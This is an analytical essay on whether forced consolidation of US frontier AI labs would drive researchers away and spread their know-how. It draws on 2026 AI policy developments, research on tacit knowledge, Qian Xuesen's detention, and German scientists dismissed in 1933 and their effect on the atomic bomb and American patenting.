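# Researcher departures and knowledge leakage if AI labs are forcibly consolidated

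## What forced consolidation would mean and what a departing researcher takes along

Forced consolidation of AI labs means that a government forces the private companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to merge into one supervised body or work under it. No government has done this. In the United States, those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Supporters want to end the race between labs, or to keep dangerous models and the methods for making them in one well-guarded place.

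One objection to forced consolidation is that a government can take over a company's offices, chips and files but cannot easily make the researchers stay. Some might refuse to work for the new body and take what they know to a startup, a lab abroad, or a project that releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The merger would then spread the knowledge its planners wanted to confine. How serious this risk is depends on how far the government goes and on what researchers can take with them when they leave.

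### The range of state control

A government can control much of what a lab does without forcing it to merge. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, describes how American control would likely escalate in stages. The first stage is visibility, in which labs report large training runs, test results and incidents. The second is conditional permission, in which officials have a say over who may use a model and whether the lab may release it. The third is operational integration, with classified projects, secure facilities and government priority on hardware. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or there is a crisis.

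Most of this range is often called soft nationalization, meaning growing state control, through contracts, orders, access rules and reviews, over labs that stay privately owned. Not all writers use the term this way. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes every version, applies "soft" to government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals.

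| Degree of control | What the government does | What changes for a researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Requires reports and tests | Some extra paperwork |
| Conditional permission | Helps decide which models a lab releases, and to whom | Finished work may stay unreleased |
| Operational integration | Runs classified work inside the lab | Some jobs need a security clearance, official permission to see secret information |
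| Forced consolidation | Compels labs to merge or work under one body | A new employer or supervisor, and no rival frontier lab at home |
| Seizure | Takes ownership | The state becomes the employer |

Forced consolidation appears near seizure in the table, but a government could do either without the other. It could seize one lab and leave the rest alone, or merge all the labs into one organization and let private shareholders keep their shares. Most of the American argument in mid-2026 was about shares. President Trump said in June that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested five percent, according to Moon (*OpenAI reportedly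 wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A government shareholding alone would not change researchers' managers, colleagues or choice of other employers, but a forced merger could change all three.

Leakage probably depends most on where else a researcher can work. A researcher who falls out with OpenAI today can go to Anthropic, and their knowledge stays among a few companies under the same laws. After a full merger, a researcher who refuses to work for the merged organization has to leave frontier work, leave the country, or join an organization outside the merger.

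### Whether consolidation is likely

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a merger in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to start a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would join more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought it implausible that the government would leave superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to a startup that foreign spies could easily penetrate.

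Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued against this picture later that year. It expected officials to take control gradually, using many small levers one at a time as their security worries grew. Unlike nuclear physics in 1942, frontier AI had more than a trillion dollars of private money behind it and tens of thousands of people working in it. Labs such as Google's were also hard to separate from their parent companies. The group listed thirteen families of levers, from inspections to government seats on company boards, and thought some combination would satisfy the US government in nearly every scenario. The list also included folding labs into a federal agency, as the most extreme option in one family.

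In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) addresses a different question, what governments should want. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Bostrom wants companies to build it under rules set by the host government, with legal obstacles to expropriation. People and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. A US national project, he points out, would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. He also thinks existing property law is sturdier than a hastily created institution.

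Bostrom's model leaves the state with plenty of power. The US government owns no stake in most of its arms manufacturers, yet it controls them closely by being their main customer, requiring security clearances, and placing its own employees in their plants. Bostrom would let the government vet an AI company's technical staff as well. In one variant, the government waives antitrust law and one company buys its competitors until it is the only one left. Some staff might also leave if labs were consolidated by purchase.

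Some writers advocate outright nationalization. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, which has not happened. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, attaches no such condition and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and say that employees who dislike that "can go elsewhere", but they do not discuss what knowledge those employees would take with them.

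### The United States in December 2026

The labs remain private, and so far the lever account fits events better than the forecast of a single project. The Cairo Review judged in June that the country was "not close to formal nationalization", although soft nationalization was under way. An executive order had just rejected licensing and set up a voluntary scheme under which labs could give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The details were nearly final by late July, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Two clashes in the first half of the year went further than this scheme: the Pentagon's threats to Anthropic and a June order on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models.

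Supervision of AI labs increased in the autumn, but there was no move toward a merger. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as continued self-regulation. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and the accord carries no penalties. The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force with no statutory authority or budget. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents, but the task force discussed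 no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. The labs are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted.

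Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the administration already does. In their account, none of the three bills would merge the companies.

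A crisis could change this quickly. The Cairo Review lists four possible triggers: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Forced consolidation therefore looks unlikely in the near term, and if it happens, it would most likely be in an emergency. The government would then have little time to negotiate terms that persuade researchers to stay.

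### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what someone can write down and another person can copy, such as code or a design. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that are hard to write down and that people learn mainly by working together. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, but much of the knowledge in laboratory science is tacit too.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, showed this in the early 1970s by studying laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970. Descriptions had been published, and the British groups Collins interviewed had competent physicists. But in *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no group had built a working laser from written sources alone. Groups succeeded only after personal contact with a group that had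 a working one. They could not learn how to build it from a go-between who had never done so, and some groups failed even with a good teacher.

Part of the difficulty was that the experts could not list everything they were doing right. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short, and people with working lasers had kept it short without realizing that the length mattered. They could not have put that in an article, but a visitor could copy the machine's layout.

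Collins studied one device, the TEA laser, at a handful of laboratories soon after its invention. Manufacturers later sold TEA lasers ready-made, so the advantage of knowing the right people did not last. A departing AI researcher can likewise take along knowledge that documents leave out, but its value falls as the technique spreads.

An AI lab holds knowledge of both kinds:

- **Code and weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the model itself. Both are fully explicit. Nobody can memorize the weights of a frontier model, so a leaver who has them has copied files, which is theft and a problem for computer security whether or not the labs merge. Stolen weights give the recipient a working model at once, but one that newer models overtake within months.
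- **Training recipes.** A recipe covers the mix of data, the design of the network, the order of the training stages and many numerical settings. A lab can write all of this down. A researcher who leaves without documents will probably remember their own part well and the rest in outline.
- **Knowledge of which experiments failed.** Labs seldom publish failures. Yet the lesson of a failure that took weeks of computing may fit in one sentence, which makes it easy to carry and hard for a former employer to trace. It can spare the recipient the same expense.
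- **Judgment in running large training jobs.** This is the most tacit of the four. Meta's researchers published a logbook for OPT-175B, a language model of 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in about two months, and when the process became unstable they went back to an earlier saved copy and changed the settings. A reader of the log can see what they did. Knowing when to wait and when to intervene on a different model and a different cluster of chips takes practice.

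That last kind of judgment also belongs to teams more than to individuals. The person who understands the data may know little about the hardware, so ten colleagues who leave together take much more than the sum of what each would take alone. AI may weaken the whole effect, because a recipient needs the departing researcher less as models supply more of the judgment. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention.

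### What has to happen for a departure to matter

Four things must all be true before a departure gives anyone else a new capability.

1. **The person leaves.** Lower pay, secrecy, vetting or an objection to military work might drive people out. The government might also exclude people who would have stayed, for example by refusing them a clearance. A researcher who retires or takes up teaching has left the lab, but the chain stops there unless they pass the knowledge on.
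2. **They join someone able to use the knowledge.** Advice on running a job across tens of thousands of chips is worth little to a group with a few hundred. The recipient needs money, capable colleagues and, for some purposes, frontier compute, the quantity of AI chips needed to develop and train a frontier model.
3. **They remember the knowledge or can rebuild it.** Tacit skill travels with the person. Exact settings fade, and may not suit the new employer's equipment anyway.
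4. **They arrive before the recipient finds it alone.** If the recipient was a month from the same discovery, the newcomer saves it a month. That saving is the marginal leakage: how much sooner the recipient gains a capability because someone joined it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 200 people consider leaving and half of those who reach each of the four steps pass it. Then 200 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ leaves about 12 people whose departure matters. The steps remove most of the risk per person, but 12 experienced researchers could be plenty for a rival. However, they will know many of the same things, and the second person to bring a given trick adds nothing. The steps also aren't independent in practice, since a capable recruiter looks for the people whose knowledge it can use.

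Losing researchers can also harm a lab regardless of where they go next. In a discussion of China, the Cairo Review warns that a nationalized lab that loses its best researchers could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

No government has forced its AI labs to merge, so every case that follows is an analogy or a partial test. The weapons scientists worked with materials and factories that a government could guard, mostly for states that had employed them from the start. The AI disputes of 2026 involve the relevant technology and people, but the labs stayed separate, so anyone unhappy could still move to a competitor. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The nuclear cases are still useful here, but only as records of what particular people carried to particular recipients and how long the recipients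 took to use it.

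## Qian Xuesen and the Chinese scientists the United States detained

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents of the time) was a Chinese engineer who helped found American rocket research in the 1940s and later ran China's early missile program. In between, the United States withdrew his security clearance, stopped him when he tried to leave, and five years later let him go to China. Qian was valuable to China, but China also had other capable engineers and a lot of Soviet help, so the common claim that American suspicion gave China its missiles overstates what one man did.

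### From Caltech to a deportation order

Qian was born in Shanghai in 1911 and came to the United States on a scholarship in 1935. He earned a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then a doctorate under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology. At Caltech he joined a small group of rocket experimenters and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American military mission, where he inspected wind tunnels and questioned Wernher von Braun, the leading German rocket engineer. By 1949 he headed a new jet propulsion center at Caltech.

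Qian had also decided to stay in America. Von Kármán tells his story in *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a chapter of his own 1967 autobiography. He had heard that Qian turned down the presidency of his old university in Shanghai on a 1947 visit because he wanted to keep working in the United States.

In the summer of 1950 the military withdrew Qian's clearance. The FBI suspected that gatherings he had attended in the late 1930s were meetings of a Communist Party unit. Qian denied being a communist. His biographer, Iris Chang, found nothing in his immigration file to show that he was a communist or a spy, though *A dragon in winter* (Day, 2008) notes that Chang never saw his full FBI file.

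Without a clearance, Qian could not do research on jet propulsion. He told Caltech's president and Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, that he would rather go back to his family in China than stay under suspicion. When Qian phoned to say he was leaving, Kimball alerted the immigration service. Kimball later told von Kármán that he had feared China would extract military secrets from Qian and hadn't wanted the United States to lose a valuable scientist.

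Agents held Qian for fourteen days, probably longer than Kimball had expected, and customs officers seized 1,800 pounds of his books and notes. Newspapers reported that a communist agent had tried to leave with secret documents. A US attorney later reviewed the seized papers and cleared Qian of that charge.

Immigration officials then ordered Qian deported as a communist alien but also forbade him to leave. He spent the next five years teaching at Caltech, reporting to the immigration service every month and staying inside Los Angeles County unless he had permission to travel. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who also lost his clearance, in 1954, remained in the United States, but Qian had a second country to go to, and its government wanted him.

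### Waiting for his knowledge to go stale

According to von Kármán, the United States detained Qian so that everything he knew would become obsolete. Day reports the same official justification, that after five years Qian would no longer know any valuable secrets.

The theory was reasonable for secrets in the narrow sense. In 1950 Qian knew details of classified projects that China would have wanted. He stopped learning new ones once he lost his clearance, and the detention kept the old ones out of China until 1955. By then American designers had moved on. As an illustration, if a missile secret loses half its value every two years, about 18 percent of the value is left after five years.

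Skill at building up a field doesn't fade in this way. Qian knew how to calculate the forces on a body moving at high speed, how to tell a promising design from a bad one, what a rocket laboratory needs, and in what order students should learn all this. He kept using much of that skill during his detention because Caltech let him go on teaching. He also took up a new subject, the theory of automatic control, and published a textbook on it, *Engineering Cybernetics*, in 1954. He therefore left America knowing more about automatic control, which guided missiles depend on, than when he first tried to leave.

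Day writes that before Qian could start a missile program in China, he had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering. These basics were in textbooks and not secret, but China had few people who could teach them well. An exact description of the newest American engine would have been of little use there because people could not yet build older ones.

Von Kármán thought the public exaggerated how much spies achieve by passing on secret plans. He wrote that it was more important to find out which subjects the other side was seriously interested in: "If I know the main line of thought, I can work out the details." As an example, he recalled that when he visited Russia, a scientist asked him about the strength of ice sheets under a moving load. He guessed at once that she wanted to get tanks across Lake Baikal in winter, and told her that Hermann von Helmholtz had published a famous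 work on the problem in 1870. Someone with that much experience can work out much of a problem from a hint and an old paper, and five years without access to secrets does little to reduce that ability.

The detention may at least have delayed China's missiles by five years, but China probably could not have made full use of Qian any earlier. In 1950 it had no missile program and was entering the Korean War. It set up a missile research organization in 1956, the year after Qian arrived, and then received Soviet missiles. With five more years of teaching, he would have had more trained students by 1956, which might have helped somewhat.

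An AI lab's training recipe probably goes out of date faster than a missile design did in the 1950s, so a shorter delay could remove most of its value. A researcher's judgment about which experiments to run would lose much less value over the same delay.

### How Washington decided to let him go

By 1954 the detentions had become a diplomatic problem. China was holding American civilians and airmen, and its officials answered complaints by pointing to the Chinese whom the United States would not let leave. In *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, Drumright (1954) told a State Department superior that very few of the detainees, if any, had enough scientific stature to endanger American security by working in China. But the Justice and Defense departments would not review the cases unless the State Department promised to trade the detainees for Americans.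 Drumright called such a trade "dubious morally and legally".

The departments reviewed the cases, and by June they had found all of the 124 people except Qian acceptable for release. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposing to let 10 or 15 go first and see how China responded, while avoiding the appearance of bargaining over hostages. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1954) described Qian as the only guided missile expert at Caltech and added that he no longer wished to leave.

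That last point was either wrong or soon out of date. Von Kármán says Qian never gave up his resolve to go. Qian also wrote to Chen Shutong, a senior member of China's legislature, and Chinese diplomats used the letter as evidence that the United States was still obstructing people who wanted to return.

President Eisenhower made the decision to free Qian. On 10 June 1955 Dulles told him that the Defense Department was doubtful about releasing two of the Chinese because they had highly classified information. According to Dulles's note of the meeting, Eisenhower replied that this should not be an obstacle and that the information was perhaps less valuable than they had thought. Eisenhower wanted to let all the Chinese go back. Three days later he approved a Defense Department decision to release the two.

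Dulles's note does not name the two men, but Qian was almost certainly one of them. Hoover (1955) reported in *Telegram 678 to Geneva* that, according to immigration service records, Qian's restraining order was the only one still in force after 24 March 1955. In their recorded exchange, Dulles and Eisenhower discussed only the secrets the two unnamed men held, and not what a man like Qian could teach or organize.

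Dulles did not announce the decision at once. On 15 June he met Krishna Menon, an Indian envoy who was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State and Krishna Menon* (1955), Dulles said he did not yet want to tell Menon officially that all the students could go. The government revoked Qian's order on 3 August, just after American and Chinese ambassadors had opened talks in Geneva. In *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, the American ambassador, Johnson (1955), reported telling his counterpart at one of the first meetings that Washington had now rescinded every such order. On 7 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) reprimanded its own ambassador for not challenging this claim, and cited Qian's letter as proof that the difficulties continued, although Qian had by then been free to leave for four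 days. He sailed from Los Angeles on the liner President Cleveland on 17 September.

Some accounts say that the United States exchanged Qian for captured American pilots. Von Kármán had heard a rumor of a swap in Warsaw and did not believe it. American officials hoped that letting the Chinese go would help free Americans, and timed the releases with that in mind. But Eisenhower had agreed to release the last two Chinese seven weeks before Qian's order ended, so the dates do not fit a one-for-one trade.

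### Whether China owed its missiles to Qian

China made Qian the first director of its missile research organization, the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of National Defense. On 27 October 1966, China announced that it had fired a missile and detonated the nuclear warhead it carried. In his autobiography, von Kármán credited Qian with making China a potential missile power in "a scant ten years". This became the usual Western view. When Qian died in 2009, the New York Times wrote that he had led China's space and missile efforts single-handedly.

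Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, called that sentence grossly inaccurate in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* (2009). He and Gregory Kulacki had written a study of China's space program, drawing partly on two volumes of Qian's letters. They found that Qian was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite. Dozens of other Chinese scientists made invaluable contributions, and many of them had also trained in the United States. Lewis and Kulacki thought the American legend of Qian owed more to ideas about great men, and to arguments over McCarthyism, than to his work in China.

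The Cox Report, produced by a US House committee in the late 1990s on China's acquisition of American technology, made a more specific accusation. The committee stated that Qian had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental ballistic missile, and said it presumed that old spying allegations against him were true. Day compared the Titan claim with the program's dates. The Air Force received authority for what became the Titan in April 1955, asked companies for bids in May, and awarded the contract in October, the month after Qian sailed. The first production missile arrived in June 1958.

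So the Titan existed only as a plan during Qian's last months in California, and by then he had gone five years without a clearance. There was no Titan technology for him to take. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) traces the claim to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In a 1998 briefing, since declassified, the agency described Qian's move to China as an unauthorized transfer of Titan technology. Day had suspected that careless congressional staff invented the claim. A former CIA analyst told Aftergood that Qian had become "a convenient boogeyman" and that nobody had checked the facts.

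The foreign missile technology China received came from the Soviet Union. Even the Cox Report, in a passage that Day quotes, lists Soviet assistance alongside Qian's guidance in the early program. The Soviets supplied their R-2, a descendant of the German V-2, and China copied it to make its first ballistic missile, which flew in November 1960. The Soviets had begun to help with nuclear weapons before Qian left California. By June 1955 the Soviet ambassador in Beijing had told a visiting diplomat that his country had given China enough atomic know-how to produce a bomb eventually, but not a bomb or a factory to make one.

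The case for Qian's importance rests on his work as an organizer. Lewis and Kulacki describe him as a major link between the scientists and engineers and the political leadership, and as essential at times to getting the bureaucracy to act. He pressed China's leaders to consider interplanetary flight even during one of the worst famines in history. They add that his enthusiasm may sometimes have set the space program back. But a poor country deciding whether to spend heavily on missiles needs someone its leaders trust to tell them that it can build them, and few people anywhere had Qian's standing. After the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, the program depended on the people Qian and his colleagues had trained.

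Qian's marginal effect is hard to quantify. Day notes that Chang, who knew the case better than most, considered his actual work on Chinese missiles murky. Without him, China would still have had Soviet missiles to copy and dozens of able engineers to improve on them. It would still have built its own missiles, though probably later, perhaps by a few years. The Soviet Union was more exposed to them than the United States was, since Day points out that the missiles Qian helped to build were aimed at the Soviet Union for several decades.

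### The other detained Chinese

After China entered the Korean War, the immigration service ordered about 150 Chinese, including Qian, to stay in the United States because their technical skills might help the new communist state. The fullest account is the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956). In the incident that drew the most attention, officials at Honolulu took nine Chinese passengers off the President Cleveland in September 1951, four years before Qian sailed on the same ship.

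Most of the detainees lived under lighter restrictions than Qian did. The United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference wrote in *Peking story (American prisoners in China)* (1954) that they could take any job and move freely inside the country, and had only to report their address and occupation every three months. The delegation said that 434 Chinese students had applied to leave since 1951, and that the US government had let 314 go and refused 120.

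The committee reported that only 39 of the roughly 150, or 26 percent, had left by the end of 1955. This suggests that most detained experts stay when they are free to go, although the count stops less than five months after the government lifted the last order. Somebody with a job, a house and children at school might easily take longer than that to move to China.

The committee also had reason to favor a low number of departures, which would support its defense of American policy. The Institute of International Education, which had helped distribute government aid to Chinese students, had set up the committee. The committee's study defended American policy, praised the country's generosity and regretted that newspapers had paid so much attention to "a few score specialists".

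Beijing gave quite different figures. *Telegram 1294 from Geneva* (Gowen, 1955) summarizes a Chinese statement of December 1955 that 38 of 103 Chinese whom the United States admitted having long held back had still not returned, which would mean that 65 had. The 103 probably combines the 27 people whom Washington had cleared by October 1954 with a list of 76 that American diplomats handed over the next year. Beijing was accusing the Americans of continued obstruction, so it had little reason to exaggerate how many had come home.

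The two counts cover different groups, and neither side was neutral. American surveys taken before the releases don't settle the matter either. In May 1954, Dulles (1954) knew of only 8 to 10 detainees who had repeatedly sought permission to leave. A month later, the State Department thought that 57 of 124 (46 percent) wanted to return. Probably between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the group went back, depending on whom one counts.

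In March 1956, Dulles (1956) asked Washington in *Telegram Secto 43 from Colombo* how many Chinese students had returned to the mainland over the years. Hoover (1956) replied in *Telegram 2293 to New Delhi* that no official totals were available, but that the government had paid the fares of 771 people. Slightly more than 80 percent of that help came in 1949 and 1950, so most of those who wanted to go home had probably left before the detentions began. The United States Delegation put departures in those two years at about 1,000.

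The committee suggested that some of the many detainees who stayed had never really wanted to leave. By applying to go and being refused, they could satisfy the communist authorities and remain in America. The committee attributed this explanation to Americans close to the aid program and offered no evidence from the detainees themselves. Time probably mattered too, since the American delegation expected in 1954 that many detainees had changed their minds because they had found permanent jobs.

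If that is right, the delay did more to weaken people's wish to leave than to make their knowledge obsolete. But it strengthened Qian's wish to leave, even though he had a professorship and two children born in America. Von Kármán wrote that Qian resented the monthly reports and came to feel that only China had helped him.

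## Scientists dismissed in Germany in 1933 and in America in the 1950s

In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed more than a thousand academics, most of them for having Jewish ancestors. Britain and the United States gained many excellent scientists as a result, some of whom helped build the atomic bomb. American officials removed scientists on a much smaller scale in the late 1940s and 1950s, excluding suspected communists from secret work one by one, as they did with Qian Xuesen. Few of the people they excluded went to a rival state. Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two engineers who did a great deal for the Soviet Union, had been spying for it before they left America.

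### The German civil service law

Hitler's government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, just over two months after he took power. Most German professors were civil servants, so the law covered them, and later ordinances extended it to other university teachers. Section 3 ordered the retirement of civil servants "of non-Aryan descent" (translated in German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*). One Jewish grandparent was enough, so officials also dismissed Christians whose colleagues may never have known of their ancestry. Section 4 let officials dismiss people for their past politics. Nobody could appeal, and those with less than ten years' service got no pension.

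The law spared people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. President Paul von Hindenburg had insisted on these exemptions, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, and the government revoked them after his death in August 1934. Most of the exempt academics lost their posts after the racial laws of September 1935. Some exempt academics had already resigned, including the physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate who left in protest ten days after the 1933 law passed. He later ran the chemistry division of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago.

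The economist Fabian Waldinger compiled yearly lists of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) reports that the government dismissed 13.6 percent of the physicists, 13.1 percent of the chemists and 18.3 percent of the mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen, one of the leading universities of the time, lost 40 percent of its physicists and almost 60 percent of its mathematicians, but no chemists. The dismissed physicists were younger than average, published more in top journals and won more Nobel Prizes, so the 13.6 percent figure understates the loss to German physics. The dismissed chemists were closer to the average of their field.

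### Where the dismissed academics went

Most of the scientists dismissed in Germany left the country. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Persecution and Escape*, traced the careers of nearly all the 1,370 academics of Jewish origin who lost their posts. By January 1939, 74 percent had emigrated, compared with 31 percent of German Jews as a whole. By January 1945, the figures were 81 and 51 percent. The Nazis murdered about 6 percent of the academics or drove them to their deaths. The United States and Britain took in the most, and universities in Istanbul and Jerusalem also hired many.

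The chemists spread out in much the same way. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) counted 93 chemists who lost university posts in Germany and Austria between 1933 and 1941. Of these, 26 went on to work in the United States and 26 in Britain, while six went to Latin America, five to Turkey and five to Palestine.

Because the government had dismissed so many people at once, foreign universities could find them easily. In April 1933, the month the law was passed, William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, founded an organization to find them jobs. In 1936 a group of the exiled scholars published a list that universities could hire from, with about 1,650 names and each person's age, former posts and specialties.

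The first to leave also helped others follow. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933 and soon settled at New York University. He found a younger colleague, Fritz John, a temporary post in Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Becker and colleagues tested whether this was a general pattern. The exemptions let some people stay longer than others, more or less by accident, so the researchers could compare academics who had worked with many early leavers with those who had worked with few. Having ten more early émigrés among their former colleagues raised academics' chance of emigrating by 1939 by about five percentage points. It also made them more likely to choose the country where those colleagues had gone. Ties to recent colleagues had about twice the effect of older ties.

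The effect was weaker in the natural sciences and medicine than in the humanities and social sciences. Becker and colleagues think this is because outsiders can judge a scientist's work more easily from publications, and so rely less on recommendations from former colleagues. AI labs keep much of their best work unpublished, so these recommendations might matter more there than they did for physicists in 1933.

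### Émigré physicists and the Allied bomb

The physicists who left Germany in 1933 took with them training and ability that they later used to work on the fission bomb. They could not have taken the idea of the bomb itself, because nuclear fission had not yet been discovered. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938 and published their findings.

Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist, lost his post in Hamburg in 1933 and went to London, then to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. He and his aunt, Lise Meitner, worked out that Hahn and Strassmann had split the uranium nucleus. By 1940 Frisch was in Birmingham with Rudolf Peierls, a Berliner who had been in England on a fellowship when Hitler took power and had stayed. Frisch was officially an enemy alien, so he could not join the secret radar work in the same department, which left him time to think about uranium.

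Most physicists had assumed that a uranium bomb would need tons of metal and be far too heavy for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 600 grams of separated uranium-235, the rare form of the element that splits most readily, would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, about 80 times their estimate, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report helped persuade American officials to move from scattered research to a full program.

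Both men later worked at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. Frisch measured how much material a chain reaction needed, and Peierls led a group that worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. Peierls reported to Hans Bethe, another émigré, who had lost his position at Tübingen because his mother came from a Jewish family. He went to England and then, in 1935, to Cornell University. As head of the Theoretical Division, Bethe oversaw the calculations of how much material a bomb required and how large the explosion would be.

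Moser and colleagues describe Bethe, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and John von Neumann as the core of the Manhattan Project. This slightly overstates their role, because Americans such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence were just as central. The project also needed about two billion dollars and more than 100,000 workers, so a country without such resources could have taken in the same physicists and still failed to build a bomb.

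Without the émigrés, Britain and the United States would probably still have worked out that a bomb was possible. James Chadwick, the English discoverer of the neutron, was moving toward the same conclusion in Liverpool. The work would have taken longer, perhaps by a year, although nobody can measure the delay. The first test took place in July 1945, so the war with Japan could have ended without the bomb if the work had taken even a few months longer.

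One refugee also passed the Allies' knowledge to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled in 1933, joined Peierls's team in 1941 and went with him to Los Alamos, where he leaked details of the plutonium bomb. He was still working inside the program and had full access to current designs, whereas a scientist who had resigned could have passed on only what they remembered.

### What American patents show about the chemists

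The bomb physicists worked in secret and rarely patented anything, so Moser and colleagues studied chemists. They looked at 166 classes of American patents in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented between 1920 and 1970. They compared the 60 classes in which at least one of these patents belonged to a chemist who had fled to the United States with the 106 in which none did. In each class, they counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

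In the émigré classes, the average rose from 149.3 patents per class per year before 1933 to 287.3 afterward, a gain of 138.0. In the comparison classes it rose from 218.4 to 248.6, a gain of 30.2. The émigré classes therefore gained about 108 more patents per class per year. Some of this difference had other causes, such as the age of the technology or worldwide advances in the field. After adjusting for these, Moser and colleagues found 75.4 extra patents per class per year, or 31 percent of the comparison classes' average of 240.9.

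The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, the researchers used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, including chemists who never went to America. These fields help predict where the émigrés would work, but the chemists could hardly have chosen them with later American growth in mind. This method gives a larger estimate of 170.1 extra patents, or 71 percent. It is the closest the study comes to measuring knowledge brought from Germany, because it relies on expertise the chemists already had.

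The 71 percent figure is also much less certain. Its standard error is 58 patents, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 284 extra patents per class per year. Only 13 émigrés held any American patents. Of the 60 émigré classes, 24 had just one émigré patent, and the extra American patenting in those classes was too small to distinguish from chance. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each class's earlier trend, the estimates became less precise, and some fell. The émigrés probably did increase American patenting, but the exact percentage is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

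Moser and colleagues found that the growth in invention came from newcomers. About 58 more inventors per year entered each émigré class than the comparison classes would predict, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. The 210,410 inventors who had patented before 1933 showed no such growth, and those who worked mostly in émigré fields became slightly less likely to patent afterward. This suggests that the émigrés did not mainly bring finished processes, which experienced American chemists should have been well placed to use.

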